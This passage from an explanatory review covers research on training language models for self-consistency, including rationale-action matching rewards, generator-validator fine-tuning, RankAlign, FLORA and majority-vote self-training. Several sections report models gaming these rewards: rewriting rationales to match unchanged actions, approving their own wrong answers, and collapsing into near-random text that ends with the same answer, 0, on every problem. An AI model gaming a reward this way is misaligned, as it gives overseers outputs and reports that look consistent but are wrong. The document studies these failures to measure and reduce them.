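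Chen and colleagues avoided a separate judge by using a slowly updated copy of the model being trained. Given the video, the question and the rationale, this copy assigns a probability to the answer. An output earns a bonus if its answer is correct and its probability is no more than 0.01 below the average for correct outputs in its group. For example, if three correct outputs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.79, so the first two receive 0.5 on top of the usual reward of 1.

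This method, which also dropped the drift penalty, raised consistency from 57.9 to 82.4 per cent and accuracy on the hardest questions from 46.7 to 53.4 per cent. But removing the penalty without adding a bonus produced about half of the gain in consistency and two thirds of the gain in accuracy. In the most consistent variant, the copy wrote a new answer from the rationale, and the reward depended on whether that answer was right. This variant reached 86.4 per cent consistency but only 49.4 per cent accuracy on the hardest questions.

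A high probability doesn't prove that the rationale supports the answer, since the copy may get the answer from the video instead. Comparing outputs within a group helps, because they all share the same video. The copy may also ignore part of the rationale if the model has learned to ignore it. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a related shortcut, in which a model that must work out which action it took can simply copy the action from the interaction history. The paper's scorer is therefore given only the situation before and after the action and a list of possible actions.

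All three scorers can reward a rationale that had no influence on the action. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to reward that influence directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. A correct decision earned a 30 per cent bonus if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The bonus did not clearly improve the model's decisions. The score rose from 0.536 to 0.549, which was within the variation between training runs.

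The bonus may also have been a poor measure of how much the reasoning influenced the decision. With no reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short could therefore change the decision by putting the model into a different mode, regardless of the reasoning's content.

### Which side moved?

Suppose a driving model approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. Its rationale says to stop in 70 per cent of outputs, but its trajectory continues in 80 per cent, regardless of the rationale. In 100 outputs, the expected results are:

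| Rationale | Trajectory | Outputs | Match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Continue | 56 | 0 |
| Stop | Stop | 14 | 1 |
| Continue | Continue | 24 | 1 |
| Continue | Stop | 6 | 0 |

The model most often writes "stop" and then drives on. It can turn this into a match by stopping or by writing a rationale for driving on. Either change would earn a reward of 1, but they are not equally easy to learn. A rationale that says "stop" earns the reward in 14 of 70 cases (20 per cent), while one that says "continue" earns it in 24 of 30 (80 per cent). Training on the match alone therefore pushes the model towards writing "continue". It also makes the model more likely to stop after writing "stop", but the model could still end up perfectly consistent while driving past the pedestrian every time.

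A reward for the correct action breaks the tie between consistent outputs. If stopping is correct and earns another point, an output that plans to stop and does so earns 2, while one that plans to continue and does so earns 1. But if the action was already right and the rationale wrong, changing the action would lose the task reward, so the model gains most by changing the rationale. In Chen and colleagues' method, a model that gives the right answer with a conflicting rationale can earn the bonus only by changing the rationale, since a different answer would be wrong. Cao and colleagues' training probably also favors changing the rationale, because the answers in its mismatched outputs were right more often than the rationales. The new rationale may contain better reasoning or just repeat the old reasoning with a new last line.

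Rewarding a match between reasoning and action can change either one, unless one is held fixed. In *Recon* (2026), a model writes rationales for actions that people have already taken. A second model, which training leaves unchanged, tries to reproduce each action from the rationale, and the reward depends on how close the reproduction is. Since the actions and the second model are both fixed, any improvement must come from the rationale.

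Training could change both the rationale and the trajectory in Alpamayo-R1, but the results suggest that much of the change was in the trajectory. When NVIDIA added the match reward to the reward for the rationale, the rationale's grade stayed at 4.5 while the average distance from the recorded path fell from 2.19 to 1.92 metres. If training had mainly changed the rationales to fit the old trajectories, the distance should have changed little and the grade would probably have fallen. But these are averages, and the model could have adopted wording that was easier to match without lowering the grade.

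As with the button games, a more direct test would score both the rationales and the actions before and after training. The experimenters could also give the trained model the rationales it wrote before training and let it act. If the driving model now stops after an old rationale that says to stop, it has become better at following its reasoning. If it still drives on, the improvement in consistency came from writing different rationales. They could then give the new rationales to the untrained model. If its actions match them as well as the trained model's do, the new rationales alone can account for the improvement.

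The model's internal activations could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. In the maze task, Okcu and colleagues used activations to estimate what the model believed about its surroundings, then measured how far its moves departed from the best choice given those beliefs and its inferred preferences. After the model reasoned, this gap was 37 to 44 per cent smaller across three sets of maze positions, even though the estimated beliefs had become less certain. Taking the same measurement before and after training could help show whether a model's actions had moved closer to its beliefs or only its rationales had changed. Experimenters would have to refit the method for reading activations after training, because training can change how the model represents the maze.

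## Training answers and judgements to agree

A model can contradict itself within one output, or across conversations by giving an answer in one and rejecting it in another. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) starts from this example and introduces both a measure, generator-validator consistency, and a way to train for it. A model is consistent when its answer to one query (the generator query) agrees with its verdict on that answer in another (the validator query).

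### Ruling out a judge that always says yes

If consistency is scored as the share of its own answers that a model accepts, a model can get a perfect score by always saying "correct", without considering the answers. Training on this score would push any model towards doing that. Li and colleagues prevent this by randomising which verdict counts as consistent.

For some tasks, the generator query randomly asks for either a right or a wrong answer. Given 89541 − 9374, the model might offer 80167 as a correct answer and 98815 as an incorrect one. The validator query then shows the model one of these answers and asks whether it is true or false. The pair is consistent only if the model says "true" when it had been asked for a right answer and "false" when it had been asked for a wrong one, so a model that always says "true" scores 50 per cent.

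For other tasks, the validator query offers two options in random order, so a model that always chooses option A also scores 50 per cent. For example, a model asked for Bruce Willis's real first name might give Walter as the correct answer and John as a misleading one. It must later pick Walter when offered both names. In the style task, the model rewrites a sentence, such as by making it more humorous, and the options are the original sentence and the rewrite.

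These precautions stop a judge that ignores the answer from scoring well, but answers and judgements can still agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, a model would score 100 per cent without doing any arithmetic if it gave an even number whenever it should answer correctly and an odd number whenever it should answer incorrectly, then judged answers by whether they were even.

A milder version of this appeared in the prompt prioritisation task. The model receives a persona, such as an advocate of gun control, and an instruction that may conflict with it, such as writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The validator query then asks which of two personas is more likely to have written the text. GPT-3.5 scored 79.6 per cent, far ahead of GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 often declined the instruction in a sentence that named its persona. Declining may have been the right response,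 but naming the persona made the validator query trivial to answer.

Li and colleagues ran these baseline tests in June 2023. The scores, in per cent, are:

| Task | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number in an equation | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia questions | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | not scored | 51.6 |
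| Average | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Guessing scores about 50 per cent, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, scored close to that on four of the six tasks. The researchers didn't score GPT-4 on harmful questions because it gave the same stock reply to all of them, so the two averages cover different tasks. Both models are now old, and these figures matter mainly as the starting point for the training experiments.

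### Training on the pairs that agree

The training method, consistency fine-tuning, needs no answer key. The model generates answers and judges them, and the researchers discard every pair in which the verdict doesn't fit the request. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs, maximising the average of

log π(y_G | x_G) + log π(y_V | x_V)

where x_G and y_G are the generator query and its answer, and x_V and y_V are the validator query and its verdict. The first term makes the kept answers more probable and the second does the same for the kept verdicts. For the next round, the trained model produces a new set of pairs, more of which agree. The researchers then go back to the original model and fine-tune it on this larger set.

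Average consistency for Alpaca-30B rose from 65.1 per cent to 85.9 after one round, 93.0 after two and 94.1 after three. The starting figure is higher than the earlier baseline of 59.9 because the prompts for the two arithmetic tasks now asked the model to show its working. The published abstract reports a rise from 60 to 93 per cent, comparing the earlier baseline with the result after two rounds. With the same prompts before and after, the gain over three rounds is 29 points.

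Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4 per cent. The improvement therefore came from selecting consistent pairs, not just from more training on the tasks. In another variant, the researchers kept every pair but labelled it as consistent or inconsistent, then put the "consistent" label in front of each test prompt. Consistency reached only 69.1 per cent with this method.

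The gains carried over to new material. Training on 40 writing styles raised the model's consistency on 12 other styles from 65.9 to 87.1 per cent. Training on one set of trivia questions raised consistency on a different set from 71.4 to 86.1 per cent, and consistency on harmful questions about new topics rose from 75.3 to 89.9. But some of the test styles, such as "humorous" and "positive", were close to training styles such as "witty" and "optimistic".

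Changing the validator query made much more difference than changing the subject. When the model had to choose between two answers to a trivia question, training raised consistency from 79.9 to 96.4 per cent. When it had to judge a single answer true or false, consistency rose only from 51.3 to 54.5 per cent. The first result is close to perfect agreement and the second is close to chance, although Li and colleagues describe the trends as similar. The gap may arise because choosing between two answers requires only a preference for one, while judging a single answer also requires a stable standard for what counts as right.

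### Agreement rose more than accuracy

Li and colleagues also scored the answers and verdicts for quality. The table shows Alpaca-30B before training and after the third round, in per cent:

| Task | Consistency | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 82.9 |
| Changing one number | 71.2 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 49.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 99.6 |
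| Trivia questions | 79.9 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.6 |
| Style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.7 |
| Average | 65.1 → 94.1 | 63.9 → 73.9 | 79.9 → 88.4 |

On average, consistency rose by 29.0 points, generator quality by 10.0 and validator accuracy by 8.5. (For generator quality and validator accuracy, the paper's abstract gives 16 and 6.3 per cent, and its main text 14 and 8.5.) These averages are only roughly comparable. Generator quality combines the share of correct answers in some tasks with GPT-4's ratings in others. The researchers measured validator accuracy on prepared examples instead of the model's own answers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on consistency and validator accuracy, but close to zero on answering a sum.

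The generator's average also depends heavily on prompt prioritisation, where its score doubled. Across the other five tasks, the average gain was 3.6 points.

Arithmetic allows the clearest comparison because sums have definite answers. Consistency in arithmetic rose by 33.6 points and generator accuracy by 5.9. The final figures imply that the model often accepted its own mistakes. Half of the requests were for correct answers, so with an overall inconsistency rate of 3.5 per cent, the model rejected at most 7 in 100 of its answers to those requests. About 27 in 100 of those answers were wrong. If both figures describe similar questions, the model gave a wrong answer and then called it right in at least 20 of every 100 such cases.

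Extra rounds of training raised consistency further without making the model more accurate overall. In the equation task, the model must change one number in an equation to reach a target result. For example, 9 × 19 + 9 × 9 = 252 becomes 180 if 19 changes to 11. Generator accuracy on this task rose from 44.1 to 63.1 per cent in the first round but fell to 47.5 by the third, while consistency rose from 82.4 to 97.0. In arithmetic, validator accuracy also peaked after one round. A developer who used consistency to decide when to stop would have chosen the third round, even though both of these accuracy scores were higher after the first.

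Consistency and accuracy diverged more sharply in a smaller model, Alpaca-7B. Its consistency in arithmetic rose from 50.4 to 86.4 per cent, while its generator accuracy fell from 39.3 to 36.9. On trivia questions, its generator score fell from 62.6 to 50.4 as its consistency rose.

### How filtering keeps a shared error

Consistency can improve accuracy because an answer that both roles support is more likely to be correct, as Li and colleagues reasoned in the 2023 version of the paper. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of inconsistency. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the line didn't rhyme. Filtering would discard that attempt and keep the ones that the model both wrote and judged correctly.

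How much this helps depends on whether the two roles make the same mistakes. Suppose the answers and the verdicts are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 9 per cent. The filter keeps these 58 per cent, and 84 per cent of the answers it keeps are correct. If instead the verdicts are wrong on exactly the questions that the answers get wrong, the filter keeps every answer and accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

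Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a model names the capitals of ten countries and then judges its answers:

| Countries | Answer | Verdict | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and four others | Right | Correct | Yes |
| Switzerland (Bern) | Right | Incorrect | No |
| Canada (Toronto), Brazil (Rio de Janeiro) | Wrong | Incorrect | No |
| Australia (Sydney), Turkey (Istanbul) | Wrong | Correct | Yes |

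Six of the ten answers are right. The filter keeps seven pairs, five of them right, so accuracy in the training data rises from 60 to 71 per cent. But training on these pairs makes the model more likely to answer Sydney and to judge that answer correct. Even if the model then corrects its mistakes about Canada and Brazil and accepts Bern, it ends up with ten consistent pairs but only eight correct answers. More rounds won't remove the last two errors, because they pass the filter every time.

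Filtering raised the share of correct answers in Li and colleagues' arithmetic data from 66 to 83 per cent for Alpaca-30B, but only from 39.3 to 42.7 per cent for Alpaca-7B. This fits the training results, in which the larger model became more accurate and the smaller one did not.

Newer evidence suggests that shared errors are common. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from the other five, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At these ratios, a model that would accept half of another model's errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of comparable errors of its own.

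Checking a model's judgements against known answers avoids this problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also trains models to judge their own answers, but it rewards verdicts that agree with a reference solution. A model that judged "Sydney" correct would lose reward. This training improved the models' answers even when they practised only judging, but the method only works where the answers are known.

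### RankAlign's wider comparison

Li and colleagues' test covers only the answers a model produces. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares how models generate and judge many candidate answers, including ones they would rarely give. The small model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" the highest probability as the completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It also agreed that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability as the completion of "A poodle is a kind of". A test of the model's top answers would miss the second mismatch, because the model wouldn't have offered "mammal".

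*RankAlign* gives each candidate answer two scores. The generator score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. The validator score is log(y / n), where y and n are the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Both scores are zero at even odds and rise with the model's support for the answer. *RankAlign* measures consistency by the correlation between the two scores across all questions and candidates. The correlation is multiplied here by 100, so 100 means the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. If the model were accurate in both roles, the scores would correlate because both would tend to be higher for right answers, so the researchers also calculated the correlation separately for right and wrong answers.

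Training works on pairs of candidates. If the generator gives one answer a clearly higher probability than another, training pushes the validator to rank them the same way by minimising

−log σ(β[log π(Yes | x_w) − log π(Yes | x_l)])

Here x_w is the validator query about the answer with the higher generator probability, x_l is the query about the other answer, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. Suppose the generator assigns a higher probability to "insect" for a bee than to "mammal" for a poodle. The loss then falls as the validator's probability of "yes" for the bee rises relative to that for the poodle. The loss does not depend on which answers are correct.

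The method raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across tasks and models, but sometimes damaged the answers. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Task | Correlation | Generator accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming categories | 76.4 → 94.2 | 83.7 → 83.8 |
| Finding synonyms in context | 58.4 → 76.6 | 77.7 → 51.1 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 6.1 → 60.0 | 99.3 → 94.8 |
| Trivia questions | 19.4 → 56.8 | 88.6 → 44.5 |

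The last two correlations cover only right answers, because those sets contained no wrong ones. Generator accuracy here counts an answer as accepted if its first token is among the model's 100 most probable. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as mild, which is fair for naming categories and for most results with Llama models, but not for Gemma on trivia questions. There the generator and validator became more consistent with each other, but both became less accurate, and the share of right answers the validator accepted fell from 63.7 to 39.8 per cent.

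Training on categories also raised Gemma's correlation for synonyms by 13.4 points, but training on trivia questions lowered its correlation for categories by 20.3 points. Training Llama-3.2-3B on trivia questions had almost no effect on its correlation for categories.

The measure in *RankAlign* is stricter than the earlier one because it covers answers the model didn't choose and how strongly the model supports each answer. It also gives no credit to a judge that scores every answer the same, because constant scores can't correlate with anything. After training with a version of Li and colleagues' method adapted to fixed lists of candidates, Gemma's correlations on categories and synonyms were slightly lower than before.

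In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then trained them on a changed version of each fact. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old answer as well as the new one. Such a model looks consistent when it judges only its own answer. Having it judge all the candidate answers would reveal that it still accepts an old answer it no longer gives.

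The correlation is more lenient than the earlier measure in one respect, though, because it doesn't change if every validator score falls by the same amount. A model could therefore reject every answer it gives and still have a perfect correlation, provided its validator scores were higher for the answers it was more likely to give. To check for consistency in the ordinary sense, a developer would have to look at the verdicts as well as the ranking.

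### Correcting for common and rare answers

Even a well-informed speaker wouldn't satisfy *RankAlign*'s measure perfectly. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, so a good judge should accept both, but most speakers use the first far more often. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called FLORA.

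They start from an idealised agent that never gives an answer it takes to be wrong when asked for a right one, and never gives one it takes to be right when asked for a wrong one. Let p_V be the agent's probability that an answer is right. Let p_G be the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a right one, and p_G′ the probability that it gives it when asked for a wrong one. Then

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

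where r corrects for any difference in how readily the agent would choose the answer in the two situations.

For example, suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that oganesson is a noble gas. If it is one, the agent would name it 1 per cent of the time when asked for a noble gas. If it isn't, the agent would name it 1 per cent of the time when asked for something that is not a noble gas. Then p_G is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, p_G′ is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and their ratio is 9, the same as 0.9 / 0.1. If the agent were equally sure about a much more familiar gas, both 1 per cent figures might be 40 per cent. The ratio would still be 9, because dividing by p_G′ removes the effect of familiarity.

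FLORA assumes that r is close to 1, as it is in this example, because nobody can measure it in a real model. The method then adjusts the generator score by subtracting either log p_G′ or the log of the answer's probability when no question is given, which takes less computation.

The adjustment closed part of the gap without any training. It raised Gemma-2-9b's correlation from 16.3 to 44.0 on a test of following detailed writing instructions. Much of the apparent inconsistency had come from comparing scores that should not have matched. The adjustment doesn't always help, though. The version that needs less compute lowered Gemma-4-31b's correlation on Python exercises from 34.1 to 22.4.

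FLORA uses the validator's ranking to train the generator, the reverse of *RankAlign*, and compares only answers to the same prompt. Unlike consistency fine-tuning, it uses correctness labels for some of the answers. With Gemma-4-31b, the correlation on Python exercises reached 76.3, compared with 49.0 for the best earlier method. With Qwen-3.5-9B, it reached 68.5, slightly below *RankAlign*'s 69.5. Validator accuracy held steady or improved under FLORA, whereas *RankAlign* made Gemma's verdicts on trivia questions less accurate.

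The frequency correction explains only part of this success. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained without it but still used it in testing, the correlation fell by 16.1 points on Python exercises and by less than 2 points on writing instructions and on naming members of categories. The labels and the comparison within a single prompt may account for much of the rest. The tests used fixed sets of answers, most of them written by other models. FLORA made the trained models rank these answers better, but the study doesn't show that they give better answers themselves.

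### Agreement in newer models

Newer models still contradict their own answers on some tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether the example fit the concept, they averaged 0.89. In another test, models had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. They averaged 0.40, with 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.13 for GPT-5.2. The samples were small, so the margins of error are wide, and GPT-5.2's score can't be distinguished from chance. The tests differ too much from those of 2023 to show how far models have improved.

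The high score for examples may also partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The consistent verdict in that test is always that the example is valid, so a model that approves every example has an advantage, even after adjusting for chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

The researchers then compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical knowledge. A rise of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake. One would expect this if agreement often came from shared errors or easy approval. But the pattern rests on differences among only ten models, and it disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within the same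 model. It also weakened substantially when they excluded one test, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The researchers didn't train the models for consistency, so the result doesn't show that such training causes mistakes.

### Judging an answer and acting on a belief

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital and later judges that answer correct, the agreement is some evidence that it has a belief about the matter, especially if it also rejects Sydney. But a learned association between "Australia", "capital" and "Canberra" could produce both outputs without affecting anything else the model does. Under the minimal notion of belief, the state must also guide action, and generator-validator tests rarely check whether it does. Asking an agent to book a flight to the Australian capital would be a better test, because the agent would have to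 use the fact without being asked about it.

The validator also has the advantage of seeing the answer in its prompt, which a model acting on a belief usually lacks. It can approve an answer because the wording resembles what it would write, or because a stock phrase gives the answer away, as with GPT-3.5's personas. A model choosing a flight has no such hint unless the prompt already names the city.

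The resemblance is closer when the judgement helps to determine an action, as when a coding agent writes a change to a program, reviews it, and installs it only if the review is favourable. Even then, agreement between the code and the review shows only that the same standard, good or bad, may have guided both. A model that has learned to approve of its own code would also install its mistakes.

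## Training on agreement among a model's own answers

Consistency fine-tuning compares an answer with the model's verdict on it. Other methods compare many answers to one question, answers to logically related questions, or answers to two versions of a prompt. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as one kind of training, which targets faults that ordinary fine-tuning misses because it scores each output separately. For example, a model might agree with one user that the flavouring MSG is safe and with another that it is harmful, and each reply can look acceptable until someone reads them together.

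### Scoring several outputs together

A consistency function, ϕ, takes a set of prompts and the model's outputs and scores how well the outputs fit together. In its simplest form, ϕ is 0 if the outputs obey a rule and −1 if they break it. For MSG, the rule could be that prompts which differ only in the user's opinion should get replies with the same meaning. A program, a person or another language model can check whether the outputs obey the rule, often without knowing the right answer. The same scheme covers generator-validator training and training a model's self-descriptions to fit its behaviour.

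Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose such a rule:

- A **hard constraint** requires the average of ϕ to be exactly 0, so the model must never break the rule. Ordinary training can't enforce this, so developers instead discard inconsistent outputs when the model is in use.
- A **weighted reward** adds λ times the average of ϕ to the usual training goal, where λ sets how much consistency counts. The model may still contradict itself if avoiding it would cost too much elsewhere.
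- **Moving towards the nearest consistent distribution** means finding the output probabilities q that obey the rule and are closest to the model's own, π, and then training the model towards them. The goal is to maximise L − KL(q ‖ π), where L is the usual training goal. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, which must be a slip, since it would reward the model for moving away from q.)

The last approach usually means generating outputs, keeping the consistent ones and fine-tuning the model on them. Li and colleagues did this with a model's answers and its verdicts on those answers.

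### Two claims that can't both be true

Suppose a model judges two claims in separate conversations. It answers "true" 80 per cent of the time to the correct claim, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", and 60 per cent of the time to "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened after the Second World War". The rule is that it must not accept both.

| Opened in 1932 | Opened after the war | Probability | ϕ | Probability after discarding contradictions |
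|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 48% | −1 | 0% |
| True | False | 32% | 0 | 61.5% |
| False | True | 12% | 0 | 23.1% |
| False | False | 8% | 0 | 15.4% |

The average of ϕ is −0.48. Imposing a hard constraint by discarding contradictory pairs gives the probabilities in the last column. These are also the nearest consistent distribution, so the third approach has the same target, but it tries to train the model's weights to produce it. A weighted reward lowers the probability of "true" for both claims. At first, it pushes about twice as hard on the post-war claim, partly because accepting that claim leads to a contradiction 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the other.

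One round of fine-tuning on the consistent pairs leaves some contradictions, because the model still judges each claim without seeing its verdict on the other. It would now accept the 1932 claim 61.5 per cent of the time, the post-war claim 23.1 per cent of the time, and both 14 per cent of the time. Further rounds push acceptance of the post-war claim towards zero, but they also lower acceptance of the 1932 claim towards 50 per cent. Only a verdict of "true" can create a contradiction, so the model becomes consistent partly by losing confidence in something it had right.

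None of these methods depends on which claim is true, so if the model had started with the two percentages reversed, the same training would have removed the correct claim.

The choice of rule also matters. Pres and colleagues' rule for contradictory claims requires the model to accept one claim and reject the other. This works for "the bridge opened before 1940" and "the bridge did not open before 1940", since exactly one of them must be true. But the claims that it opened in 1950 and that it opened in 1960 contradict each other and can both be false. A model that correctly rejected both would lose reward and could regain it by accepting one of them.

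### Rewarding the majority answer

A model asked the same question many times should give the same answer each time. In mathematics, a capable model's most common answer is right more often than one of its answers picked at random, so developers can use the most common answer in place of an answer key.

*Self-consistency preference optimisation*, which Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the votes among a model's own answers into preference pairs. If 12 of 16 responses give the answer 42, three give 40 and one gives 7, training raises the probability of a response ending in 42 relative to the one ending in 7.

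*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the votes as a reward and trains the model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the responses and rewards those that match the label. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) recount in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, the model's single answers were on average more accurate than its majority vote had been at the start, so it had done more than learn to repeat its original votes.

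Earlier methods usually stopped after one or a few rounds of voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training continues. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. The updated model then produced the votes for the next step. The researchers trained separate copies on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME contests, and 17,398 harder ones from the DAPO dataset, then tested each copy on three other sets of contest problems.

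At its best, the training roughly doubled the model's accuracy, whichever problems it used. With the MATH and AIME problems, it did about as well as training on the right answers. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of what training on the right answers achieved, and then fell sharply. Accuracy also fell sharply with MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

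Accuracy collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal strategy under the reward, because if a model answers 0 to everything, its answers to each question all agree.

The collapse can also cause a model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. In one example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers worked through a problem correctly and then gave its final answer as 0.

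### How voting entrenches a common error

A model can also become unanimous and wrong on a single question without giving the same answer to every other question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how this happens. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model as it stood at the start of the round. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new probability would be

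p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. Take a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Suppose a model answers 10 cents half the time and 5 cents 35 per cent of the time. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7:

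| Round | 10 cents (wrong) | 5 cents (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.98 while accuracy falls from 35 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the model had started out giving the correct answer, 5 cents, 50 per cent of the time and 10 cents 35 per cent of the time, the same training would have made it almost always right. A weaker penalty for drifting speeds up the change in either case.

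Real training is slower and less certain, because each step moves the model only part of the way and the votes depend on chance. With 32 samples, 5 cents would win the first vote in this example roughly one time in six. A few lucky early votes could therefore turn the model towards the right answer, but 10 cents is more likely to win, and each win makes it more likely to win again.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. They rewarded confident outputs instead of using majority votes, but in their analysis both methods strengthen the answer a model already prefers. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only made the model surer of its original answer, right or wrong. The model switched from a wrong answer to the right one in two cases, and from the right answer to a wrong one in the remaining case.

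### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on one problem at a time leaves out how problems affect each other. Every problem in a batch changes the same weights, so the model's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle also depends on what it learns from the other problems.

Wilson and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-4B-Base, training it on batches of 256 problems with 16 answers to each. In measurements on related models, a problem's own label typically accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems compared, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82 per cent of them.

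This works because the wrong labels mostly push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out, while the correct ones share a direction. To test this explanation, the researchers corrupted the rewards for answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared the resulting update with the one that correct rewards would give. They scored the match from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Reversing about 20 per cent of the rewards at random left the score at about 1, but reversing the same share according to response length lowered it to 0.29. Reversing 31 per cent by length lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

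A model's errors on unrelated problems may therefore do little damage, but training could reinforce a mistake that it makes in the same way on many problems. Answering 10 cents might be an example if it comes from a general habit of subtracting the numbers in a question without checking the result. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case, because once 0 starts to win votes, every problem trains the model to give that same answer.

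Even when training did not collapse, majority votes worked less well than correct labels. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the model's majority-vote accuracy on the 500 problems from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on correct labels had raised it to 84.5. The accuracy of a single answer rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. With votes, the model mostly learned to give its majority answer more reliably.

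Twenty steps is also too short to rule out a later collapse. Wilson et al. found that errors were already building up slightly faster than chance would predict over nine steps. They also used only one model for the training runs. In longer experiments, He et al. tried many settings, and nearly all eventually made the model worse. Even with their most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on majority votes failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been specially trained in mathematics.

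The number of training problems also seems to affect whether the model collapses. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In another test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its answers to them became more unanimous and it never learned the right ones, yet its accuracy on other contest problems improved. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

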